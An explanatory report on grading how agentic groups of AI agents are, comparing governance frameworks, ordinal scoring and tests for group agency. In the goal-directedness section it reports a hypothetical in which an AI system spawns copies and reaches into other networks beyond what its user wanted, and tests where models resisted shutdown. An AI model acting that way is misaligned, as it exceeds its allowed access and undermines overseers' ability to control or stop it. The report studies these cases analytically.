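# Scoring How Agentic a Group of AI Agents Is

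## AI agents, groups of agents and what a score describes

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions in an environment with limited outside direction. Agenticness is the degree to which a system does this. Researchers and regulators in AI governance use the term to work out how much supervision a system needs. They usually grade a system on several dimensions, such as how far it can act without direction, how complicated a goal it can pursue and how much it can change in the world. The set of scores, one for each dimension, is the system's agentic profile.

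Researchers designed these scales for single systems. Companies now often deploy agents in groups, whose members divide up a task, give one another instructions and check one another's work. An assessor can draw up a profile for each member and another for the group as a whole. How the group's profile relates to its members' profiles is an open problem. It matters in practice because an organisation that assesses its agents one at a time may misjudge the group as a whole.

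### What an agent consists of

Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next word of a text. This training enables the model to follow written instructions and write code. On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers add software that turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this software scaffolding.

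IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, lists the main parts of an agent. An agent has a model, instructions that set out its role and limits, and tools, which are programs the model can call to search the web, write to a database or make a payment. It usually also has a memory, which stores information from earlier steps or sessions. It operates under controls, such as access permissions and points at which a human must approve an action. One agent can also serve as a tool for another, and many groups work this way.

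What makes these parts an agent is a loop. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write it out formally. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which begins as nothing more than the task. The model takes the history as input and outputs an action $\alpha_t$, a call to some tool with particular settings. The environment returns an observation $o_t$: a search for a file, say, returns "Found 5 files". The software then appends the action and the observation to the history, and the model takes the longer history as its next input:

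$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's decision function, which the model supplies, $E$ is the environment, and $\oplus$ means "append". When the history becomes too long for the model to process at once, the software truncates it, which is one reason agents lose track of long tasks.

The loop, in which each step depends on the result of the last, also distinguishes agents from what Reid and colleagues call workflows. In a workflow, a programmer chains several language-model calls in a fixed order. For example, one call translates a complaint, the next classifies it and a third drafts a reply. Reid and colleagues do not count this as an agent because the programmer has settled the steps beforehand.

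### How developers arrange agents in groups

A group is a set of AI agents that interact, and its topology is the pattern of who can communicate with, instruct or check whom. Kim and colleagues compared four topologies, picked to separate the effect of having a coordinator from the effect of letting members communicate with each other.

In an independent group, the members work in parallel and exchange no messages. A program collects their outputs, and in the version that Kim and colleagues tested, it joins them without comparing them or taking a vote. For example, five agents might each read the same supplier contract for risky clauses, and the buyer would receive five lists, one after another.

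A centralized group has a coordinator (many sources say "orchestrator") that divides the task, hands the parts to other members and combines their results. The other members communicate only with the coordinator. Reid and colleagues give the example of a research pipeline in which separate agents search the literature, summarise it, write prototype code and validate the results. They add that these agents generally cannot see the whole task, so a coordinator that divides it badly spoils all their work.

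In a decentralized group, every member can message every other and none is in charge. The members debate in rounds until they reach a consensus. For example, agents with different specialisms might diagnose a breakdown in a company's operations by proposing causes and criticising each other's proposals. A hybrid group has a coordinator as well as some direct links between members. Two coding agents, each building half of a checkout page, could agree directly on names for the fields they share and go through the coordinator for everything else.

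A group's overhead does not simply rise with its number of links. With ten members, a coordinator needs nine links, while a fully decentralized group has 45, one for each pair. Kim and colleagues measured overhead relative to a single agent as 58% for independent groups, 263% for decentralized ones, 285% for centralized ones and 515% for hybrids.

Groups can also be sorted in other ways that overlap with these four. IMDA describes a sequential pattern, in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Reid and colleagues also ask whether the members share a goal. For example, a company's personnel, finance and IT departments may each run an agent with its own ongoing job, and the three agents may exchange messages only when a new employee arrives.

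The number of members is also a poor guide to what a group can do. In one test by Kim and colleagues, agents had to craft objects in the video game Minecraft. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A centralized group split the same job among three agents, but only one of them did necessary work. Of the other two, one researched a recipe that could be looked up instantly, and the other checked an inventory that all of them could already see.

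From here on, this report uses an invented example. The owner of an online shop tells a group of ten agents to "increase repeat orders", without saying how, and reads a weekly summary. One agent, the coordinator, writes the tasks. Eight coders carry them out in test environments, which are copies of the site that customers don't see. The tenth, the release agent, is the only one that can change the live site.

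The group is centralized, but its members don't all take direction from the same person or agent. A principal is whoever gives an agent its task and may direct or stop it. The shop owner is the group's principal. A coder gets its tasks from the coordinator, so its immediate principal is another agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) expressly allows for this possibility.

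### Degrees, dimensions and ordinal scales

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of sorting systems into agents and non-agents because they saw no clear line between the two. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, illustrate the point with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, open the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write everything down. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and compiling itself. Many systems do some of these steps and leave the rest to the user.

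Grading also has a regulatory purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a single standard for very different agents would put needless barriers in front of the weak ones or leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of the strong ones. A case study in IMDA's framework describes similar reasoning at Dayos, a company that sells automation software and runs an agent on its own internal IT requests. Dayos limits what the agent may do by type of request, which it could not have decided just from knowing that the system is an agent. The agent completes 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it writes a diagnosis and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

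A single scale would still not be enough, because a system can have more of one agentic property and less of another. IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. It applies both to software engineering, where one agent may search and read any file on its own initiative but cannot write to files or reach outside systems. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step. The first has more autonomy and the second has a larger action-space, and a single ranking would hide that they need different safeguards. A developer can also change an agent's autonomy without changing the model, so *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability.

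None of these dimensions measures anything like a will. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, and Shavit and colleagues also distinguish agenticness from consciousness.

The published frameworks differ in which dimensions they use, but where they number the levels, the numbers mostly form an ordinal scale, which means they only rank the levels. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system can carry out a range of tasks, but its principal has to stay engaged and ready to take over at any time. At level 4, it can perform all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it when those circumstances do not hold. A level 4 system has more autonomy than a level 2 system, but this does not mean it has twice the autonomy, and there is no reason to think that the step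 from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

Because only the order of the scores carries information, a conclusion is sound only if it holds however the levels are renumbered, as long as their order stays the same. Comparisons of averages do not meet this condition. If one pair of agents scores 1 and 4 and another scores 3 and 3, the averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second pair ranks higher. Renumbering level 4 as 10 and level 5 as 11 changes nothing about the agents or their order, but the averages become 5.5 and 3, and the first pair ranks higher. A claim that one system scores higher than another on the same dimension holds under any such renumbering. Scores on different dimensions cannot be compared even this way, because level 4 for autonomy and level 4 for generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, are not equal amounts of anything.

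### Three things a group score could mean

Someone who asks how agentic the shop owner's ten agents are might want any of three answers.

They might want the spread of the members' scores, which is ten profiles side by side, perhaps with the highest and lowest level on each dimension. This is the easiest answer to produce because the existing scales apply to each agent directly. It describes each agent but not the combined effect of the coordinator's tasks, the coders' work and the release agent's access to the live site.

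They might instead want a score for the whole group, treated as one system. The assessor includes all ten agents in that system, leaves out the shop owner, and rates it on the same scales as a single agent: how much direction it needs, what goals it can handle, and what it can change. Messages between the agents then count as internal steps, much like those in a single agent's loop. Below, "group score" mainly has this sense, and a "group profile" is the agentic profile of a group scored this way. This approach fits at least one current usage. OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* notes that "agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents.

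Or they might mean the score of a group agent, a group whose joint behaviour is well explained as that of one agent pursuing a goal. Calling a group an agent is a stronger claim, and it needs its own test before any scoring starts. The agents of the three departments can be scored as one system even if no single goal explains what they do, because one can still ask what they change together with no human in between.

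With the group profile fixed as the score of the whole, the central question has an exact form. Write $s_d(i)$ for the level of member $i$ on dimension $d$, and $S_d(G)$ for the level of the group. The group profile exceeds its members' profiles when, for at least one dimension $d$,

$$S_d(G) > \max_i \, s_d(i)$$

The condition holds when the group scores higher than every member on at least one dimension. It depends only on the order of the levels, so an ordinal scale is enough. The question is whether real groups meet the condition, and on which dimensions.

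A group can outscore each of its members on one dimension or another without exceeding them in the sense above. Suppose one member scores 4 for autonomy and 1 for generality, another scores 1 and 4, and the two together score 4 and 4. The pair outscores the first member on generality and the second on autonomy, but on each dimension one member already reaches the pair's level. The pair has both strengths, which neither member does, but it has not raised either one. A regulator may well care about such a combination too, but it is a different finding.

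The comparison also depends on scoring each member as it operates in the group. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and environment. For scoring purposes, a coder confined to a test environment is a different agent from the same model with access to the live site.

There is some reason to expect that members' scores will not be enough to tell how agentic a group is. Reid and colleagues warn that a collection of safe agents may not be a safe collection, and IMDA says that interacting agents can behave in ways that no one could predict from testing each alone. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because IMDA refers its readers to Reid and colleagues on these risks. Both warnings also concern safety and predictability, and a group can become less predictable without becoming more agentic.

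*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel. It proposes measuring a group's "collaboration gain" as $\Gamma = \Phi_M / \Phi_S$, where $\Phi_M$ is the group's performance on a task and $\Phi_S$ is the best performance a single agent can achieve with the same total computation. A value above 1 means that working together achieved something that extra computation alone would not have. Like the group profile, $\Gamma$ treats the group as one system. But it is a ratio, which is meaningful for quantities like accuracy but not for ordinal levels, and its baseline is a single agent with the whole group's resources, which may be far more than any actual member has. It also measures success, which Shavit and colleagues distinguish from agenticness. A group could score below 1 and still need less direction than any of its members.

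## Frameworks that grade how agentic a single system is

To score a group as one system, an assessor has to use scales written for single systems. Four frameworks supply most of the relevant dimensions. They overlap a good deal, since the later ones cite the earlier ones, but they divide agenticness differently and sometimes use the same word for different things. The same group can therefore score high or low depending on which definition the assessor picks.

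### Four ways of dividing up agenticness

Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harms from systems that their developers do not fully control. They named four characteristics that increase a system's agency (their word for agenticness), especially in combination, but chose not to define agency itself. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a given goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if built or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions far into the future.

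They explain the idea through principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party delegates a task to another that has different information and incentives. Here, the shop owner is the one delegating. The instruction "Increase repeat orders" doesn't specify a method, the release agent changes the live site without asking a person, and a loyalty scheme might take months to work.

Shavit and colleagues define how agentic a system is by how well it can adapt while pursuing complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. They divide this definition into four dimensions. Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. Environmental complexity rises with the number of domains, interested parties and tools involved, and with the length of time the system has to operate. Adaptability is how well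 the system handles the unexpected. For example, a human customer-service worker can deal with an unprecedented request that a rule-based system cannot. Independent execution is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention.

The philosopher Dung proposed five dimensions of agency in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024): goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Planning and efficacy come from Chan and colleagues, who call efficacy "directness of impact". Intentionality, which the other three frameworks lack, is the ability to act for reasons. In Dung's view, a program that chooses its actions by calculating the value of their likely outcomes is strongly goal-directed, but that alone does not make it act for reasons. It would act for reasons if it also had beliefs that it could combine with different wants and revise on new evidence,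 and if it could reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether these abilities are necessary.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worked from seven definitions of an AI agent that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. They found autonomy, efficacy and the pursuit of goals in all seven, and added generality as a fourth dimension, though only some of the definitions imply it. Of the four frameworks, only theirs has numbered levels, from 0 to 5 on each dimension. They adapted the autonomy levels from those that car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. The levels below come from the 2025 preprint.

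Researchers have kept proposing new lists of criteria. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) grades systems on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning, autonomy and temporal coherence (how well a system keeps track of its situation over time). *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses seven capacities, the last being autonomy, the ability to exercise the other six without outside control. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reported that the field still had no standard definition of an agent.

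### Where the dimensions correspond

The table matches the four main frameworks by what each dimension grades. A dash means that a framework has no dimension for it.

| What the dimension grades | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating without direction | Closest to directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy |
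| Working out how to reach a goal | Underspecification | Adaptability, in part | Autonomy, at its higher level | Autonomy, and the top level of goal complexity |
| Affecting the world with no human in between | Directness of impact | Independent execution, in part | Efficacy | Efficacy, in part |
| Size and importance of the effects | – | – | – | Efficacy |
| Pursuing a goal at all | Goal-directedness | Assumed | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity, above level 0 |
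| Difficulty of the goal | – | Goal complexity | – | Goal complexity |
| Planning over time | Long-term planning | Environmental complexity, in part | Planning | Goal complexity, in part |
| Range of tasks | – | Goal and environmental complexity, in part | – | Generality |
| Acting for reasons | – | – | Intentionality | – |

Autonomy causes the most confusion. Chan and colleagues distinguish it from agency because they think the word combines things that an assessor should separate. They call factory robots autonomous but not agentic, since the robots may run for long periods without an operator but never leave the factory and affect only the product they are making. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the same robots would score high on autonomy and low on generality. The two frameworks describe the robots in nearly the same way but differ on whether high autonomy alone makes a system more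 agentic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, which is close to directness of impact.

"Efficacy" has two quite different meanings. A system that drafts interest-rate decisions for officials who always adopt them has no efficacy in Dung's sense, because a person takes every action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would give it a substantial score, because their scale counts influence through people and gives weight to how consequential the setting is.

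Frameworks also differ in where they count the range of tasks a system can do. Shavit and colleagues compare a program that plays any board game with one that plays only chess, and count the difference as environmental complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use nearly the same contrast to separate two levels of generality. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, but what they call goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, so their scores still reflect some generality.

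Bent's published comparison of the frameworks is unreliable where it pairs Shavit and colleagues' goal complexity with Chan and colleagues' long-term planning. Bent pairs them because both concern complex, long-term objectives, but a goal's difficulty doesn't determine how long it takes. Finding the flaw in a proof can be hard but take little time, while watering a garden is easy even if it goes on all summer. Shavit and colleagues list long time horizons under environmental complexity, not goal complexity.

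### Four published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate their method with four systems. AlphaGo is Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, ChatGPT-3.5 is an early chatbot without tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a later language model that could operate a browser and other software, and Waymo's system drives cars. All four descriptions are now old, so they show how the scoring works but are not a guide to current systems.

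| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but people start the games and deal with technical problems, and it can change only a simulated board. Waymo's car acts on the physical world, where its effects on passengers and other traffic are hard to undo, but it can only drive.

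Dung gives a rule for when one system counts as more agentic than another overall: it must score at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The rule compares levels only within a dimension, so it works on ordinal scales. It ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo above AlphaGo, based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles of the four systems. It leaves the other three pairs unranked. For example, Waymo scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

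Dung's rule also differs from the test for whether a group exceeds its members. In the earlier pair, one agent is strong on autonomy and the other on generality. Dung's rule ranks the pair as more agentic than either member, although the pair does not exceed the better member on either dimension. If a group exceeded all its members on efficacy but fell below one of them on autonomy, Dung's rule would not rank it above that member.

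Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign levels by judgement, based on what they know of each system, and they say that reliable measures have yet to be developed. Their reasons do not always fit the levels they assign. For example, they put ChatGPT-3.5 at the goal-complexity level for systems that can break a goal into subgoals, but remark that it lacks the reasoning to do this once a goal is complex enough.

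Researchers disagree about how agentic the same kind of system is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 level 2 on both autonomy and efficacy. Dung says that a language model without added tools lacks both, because it starts only when someone prompts it and only produces text. Bent would not score a simple chatbot at all, because Bent requires an agent to make a lasting, measurable change to its environment, pursue goals over several steps and keep track of its situation between interactions, and says that simple chatbots typically do none of this. A group's score on one framework therefore can't be meaningfully compared with its members' scores on another. Even within one framework, the same assessor should probably score both the group and its members.

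Lassiter and Bent sorted published metrics under Bent's five dimensions, but many of these metrics measure how well an agent performs, which limits their use for grading how agentic it is. The Tool Dexterity Index, for example, awards an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, deducts half a point for ignoring a better tool and a full point for misuse, and divides the total by the number of opportunities to use a tool. A careful agent with one harmless tool could therefore outscore a clumsy agent that controls a payment system.

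An assessor also has to decide whether to score what an agent's design allows, what its permissions allow or what it actually does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score a system with the tools and environment it has in use. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (2026) instead defines three levels based only on the changes that an agent's design would allow it to make to its own coordination architecture, the arrangements by which it works with other components. It does not consider permissions or behaviour. An agent at the top level might be able to execute code and rewrite its own configuration but have permissions that confine it to the work of the lowest level.

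In the shop, a coder that can run programs might be able to change which agent instructs which, even though its permissions limit it to test copies of the site. It would score high on capability but low as deployed. The taxonomy favours capability because permissions and monitoring may fail. Scoring members as they operate in the group is still the right basis for comparing them with the group, but those scores hold only while the controls work.

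### The objection that agency is a relation

The frameworks above all treat agenticness as a property that systems have in degrees. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject this view and criticise Chan and colleagues, Shavit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another in particular settings, and that it involves having to answer for one's actions. On this view, agency is not located inside any system, and it makes no sense to say that a system's agency is "increasing".

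They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity. They also point to a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not. They suspect that companies have a motive for presenting their products as agents, since a company that persuades the public may be able to shift the blame for harm onto the product.

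Chan and colleagues had already answered the charge about blame by separating agency from responsibility. They compare a company that deploys a harmful system to an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Shavit and colleagues likewise want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm from an agentic system. Chan and colleagues also argue that denying machine agency is risky, because people who rule it out in advance will not notice when they are handing over control. On this reading, the scales measure how much control people have given up, and people remain responsible.

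This reply works for the dimensions that concern control. Whether a person approves each change to the shop's live site is a fact about how the shop runs, and it doesn't depend on whether the owner thinks of the software as an agent. A relational property can also have degrees, as distance does. Bent, following the philosopher Müller, treats autonomy as relational and graded, so that an agent is autonomous to the extent that it can act without guidance from others. Timaite and Castelle themselves accept that some published autonomy levels are relational insofar as they depend on how much control a person exercises. Their objection is to the top level, which presents full autonomy as a property that a system could attain.

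The reply is weaker for goal-directedness. Dung says that a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it helps someone predict, understand or control its behaviour, so the definition involves an observer. Dung answers that a useful attribution picks out a real pattern in the behaviour. This seems right for a chess program but is less clear for a group of agents, where one observer may see a common goal and another may see several agents doing separate jobs.

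Timaite and Castelle are also right that the scales leave out accountability, such as being open to blame or having duties to others. They checked six definitions of agents or autonomy from the 1990s and found an element of accountability in only one. It came from Castelfranchi, a researcher on multi-agent systems, who thought that an agent might owe another a favour in return for help. None of the four frameworks grades accountability either. Even if researchers state that responsibility stays with people, a company can still argue otherwise in court.

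### What the frameworks already say about groups

None of the four frameworks has a separate scale for groups, but several allow for a group to be an agent. Dung wants an account of agency that does not depend on how a being came about, partly so that it can include groups. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents may itself be capable of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel survey seven definitions, including one by Masterman and colleagues in which an agent architecture may comprise a single agent or several working together on a problem. If that definition is correct, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales apply to a group without modification.

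Nobody in this literature has clearly used such a framework to score a group of agents. Bent comes closest, with a single profile for the "generative agents" of Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on language models. Bent credits them with coordinating with other agents and remembering their own experiences. These are abilities of an individual inhabitant, so the profile describes a typical member and not the town.

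Small differences in wording matter when agents work together. Chan and colleagues count an impact as direct if no *human* mediates it, while Dung's efficacy requires that *no one else* does. In the shop, a coder's work reaches customers only through the release agent. The coder's impact is direct on Chan and colleagues' definition, because no human steps in, but indirect on Dung's if another AI agent counts as someone else. The group as a whole needs no outside help, so its impact is direct on both definitions, and it outscores its coders on this dimension only under that reading of Dung's.

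The frameworks also differ on who can be a principal. Chan and colleagues treat principals as human, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also allow AI systems. A coding agent that checks every step with the coordinator has little autonomy relative to the coordinator but may have a lot relative to any person.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to scoring combined effects when they say that efficacy rises sharply once a service with hundreds of millions of users adopts an agent. The agent itself need not change for this to happen. However, their efficacy levels do not count copies, and they mention scale of impact only as something a future version might add.

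Shavit and colleagues treat a group as a unit for one practical purpose, shutdown. They say that if an agent starts other agents, the original user should be able to shut all of them down. They also describe a risk that testing one agent at a time would miss. Suppose a company's loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time, and a few employees handle the failures. If the chatbots share a flaw that makes all of them fail at once, lending stops. Testing one chatbot could reveal the 1% rate but not how often they would all fail together.

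Official guidance has begun to address groups of agents directly. The OECD's use of "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents and IMDA's warning about testing agents one at a time both support assessing the whole group, but neither provides a way to decide what level to give it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, and recommend regular reassessment because new tools or a new deployment can alter a profile. A group's profile can also change when its membership changes. If the shop owner replaced the release agent with a person, the other nine agents would be unchanged, but the group could no longer change the live site by itself.

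A group needs a goal before its other scores mean much. Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness also scores zero on every other dimension, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that something without a goal is not an agent. A single agent usually meets this condition easily because someone has given it a task, but the members of a group can each have a task without the group pursuing any goal. By this standard, the personnel, finance and IT agents that exchange messages about a new employee might have no group profile at all, even though an assessor could list everything they change together.

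## Goal-directedness: when a group acts as one agent

Scoring something requires knowing its boundary, and it is often unclear where one AI agent stops and the next begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an invented example. A user in 2030 lets Claude, Anthropic's AI system, speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults a service that runs on another company's model. A cluster of small, cheap agents probes the user's router and nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. No one can work out which agent approved this, or even how many agents there were. The Claudes might count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because the original and its copies each had their own task and memory.

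Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification. Thin identity links each AI action to a human principal, and thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. They count agents by goals because a penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals. In their example, Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets her way, punishing only one still achieves nothing, and the law has to treat them as a single agent.

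On this view, the eighteen Claudes are one agent if it makes no difference to any of them which one succeeds, and several if each is trying to complete its own part. Arbel and colleagues cite some evidence that models' goals may extend to their copies. In tests by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when the prompt described the computer as holding their only copy. They may have resisted less without that wording because other copies would carry on. But the wording also made the shutdown sound more final, which could explain the increase by itself.

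An assessor usually has to infer goals from behaviour and can get them wrong. Arbel and colleagues point out that two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same goal. In the shop, for example, a coder that builds a discount page and a release agent that refuses to publish it may both be trying to increase repeat orders.

### Judgements that most members reject

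A group may not reason well even if its members share a goal and each reasons well. Suppose three of the shop's coders review each change, and the group should publish it only if it is free of errors (p) and will bring customers back (q). The coders judge one change as follows.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Coder 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Coder 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
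| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each coder's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects "p and q", so a group that adopts the majority view on every question contradicts itself. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already found it in courts where several judges decide, for example, whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable.

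The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conclusion, which means holding the change back. It can instead vote on p and q and derive the conclusion from the results, which means publishing a change that two of its three members would have held back. In an example from List and Pettit, this second procedure overrides every member. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes two to one, so a group that votes on the premises accepts the sacrifice.

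Other procedures share this problem with majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can turn every possible combination of members' consistent judgements into complete and consistent group judgements if it treats all members alike and applies the same rule to every proposition. To be reliably consistent, a group has to relax one of these requirements, for example by letting its answer to one question depend on the votes on others. The conflict can also build up over time. A political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence has limited what it can consistently decide about other spending in September. A group of AI agents that keeps a shared record of its decisions could have the same problem.

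List and Pettit conclude that a group can hold a judgement that most of its members reject. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) builds on this to argue that some groups are agents in their own right. List sets three conditions for an agent: it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Both a company and a software system can meet these conditions. List describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people and their organisation instead of electronics. List mainly compares human groups with AI systems, but the conditions don't exclude a group whose members are AI agents.

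Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent. List says that workers on strike bring about a joint effect and may share intentions, but the agents are still the individual workers. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree about its aims, as long as its behavior can't be explained without treating it as one.

Flanagan (2017) disputes the inference from the voting results to group agency. In Flanagan's view, a group's intention must follow from its members' attitudes by some rule, such as majority voting, so the results show that group agency, unlike individual agency, is not rational.

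Whoever is right, the dilemma gives no reason to score a group higher than its members. The coders who vote on premises publish a change that two of them would have held back, but the group is no more goal-directed than they are. If they vote on every question separately, the group may be less goal-directed than any of them, because the group, unlike each member, has no consistent view to act on.

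### A causal test for group agents

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test that does not depend on voting. The test is whether a group's behaviour would change in the same way as a single agent's if its circumstances changed.

The analysis starts with a detailed causal model of the group's members, which has two layers. One layer contains events, such as an action and the reward that follows, and the other contains the mechanisms that determine those events. An agent's mechanism is its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The environment also has mechanisms, such as the chance that a discount leads to another order.

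A mechanism counts as an agent if it responds rationally to a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use a standard called best response. Whatever the setting $c$ of all the other mechanisms, the agent's policy $s$ must be one that maximises its expected utility $U$:

$$s \in \arg\max_{s'} \; \mathbb{E}_{s',\,c}[U]$$

This definition alone would count any mechanism as an agent, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes all policies equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings. A coder that tests more thoroughly when errors would do more harm could qualify, unlike a script that always runs the same tests.

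The next step is to look for a simpler model in which one unit stands for the whole group. The simpler model needs a translation $\tau$ for events and a translation $\omega$ for interventions, which are deliberate changes to the mechanisms. It is valid if translating before or after working out the effects of an intervention $y$ leads to the same result:

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V);\, y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*;\, \omega(y)\big)$$

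Here $V$ and $V^*$ are the events in the detailed and simple models. The equation must hold for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, including no intervention. The members form a group agent if the model is valid and the unit that stands for them is an agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. The actor chooses the action that the critic scores highest, and the critic tries to predict the reward as accurately as possible. Neither has the goal of maximising the reward, since the actor can meet its goal even when the critic's score is wrong, and the critic can meet its goal even when the reward is low.

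Suppose the actor can take action 0 or 1, each of which leads to either state A or state B. State A brings a reward 20% of the time and state B 90%. Action 0 leads to state B 30% of the time and action 1 60%. The critic's best predictions are then $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.41$ for action 0 and $0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.62$ for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If the two states swap their chances of reward, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the pair's choices match such an agent's for all such probabilities, so the simpler model is valid and the pair is a group agent that pursues the reward. The simpler model also explains why the pair has an incentive to influence the state, which analysing the actor and critic separately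 would miss.

The proof assumes a critic that predicts as well as possible. During training, critics make mistakes, and the actor acts on those mistakes. Even with a perfect critic, the pair has a different goal from its members but is no more goal-directed than they are. Chan and colleagues grade goal-directedness by how far a system acts as if built for a particular objective, and the actor and the critic already respond perfectly to their own objectives.

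Agents that share a goal do not necessarily form a group agent either. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents have the same utility function and each chooses 0 or 1. They get 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. The pair therefore fails the test, although it would pass if each agent correctly assumed that the other would adapt. This is a problem for counting agents by their goals, because Anna and Betty could want exactly the same things and still not act as one agent.

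Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent when three conditions hold: no member changes its policy in response to changes in the other mechanisms, the simpler model keeps every distinction in the information the group acts on, and every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model. Under these conditions, the members follow the same policies in every setting, so the group always responds to the same information in the same way, whereas a non-trivial agent changes how it responds in at least some settings.

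The condition about information matters because a simpler model can make a fixed policy look flexible. For example, a script might give a discount to new customers but not to returning ones. If a model doesn't distinguish between the two groups, the share of customers who get a discount rises whenever the proportion of new customers does. The script then seems more generous, although its rule hasn't changed.

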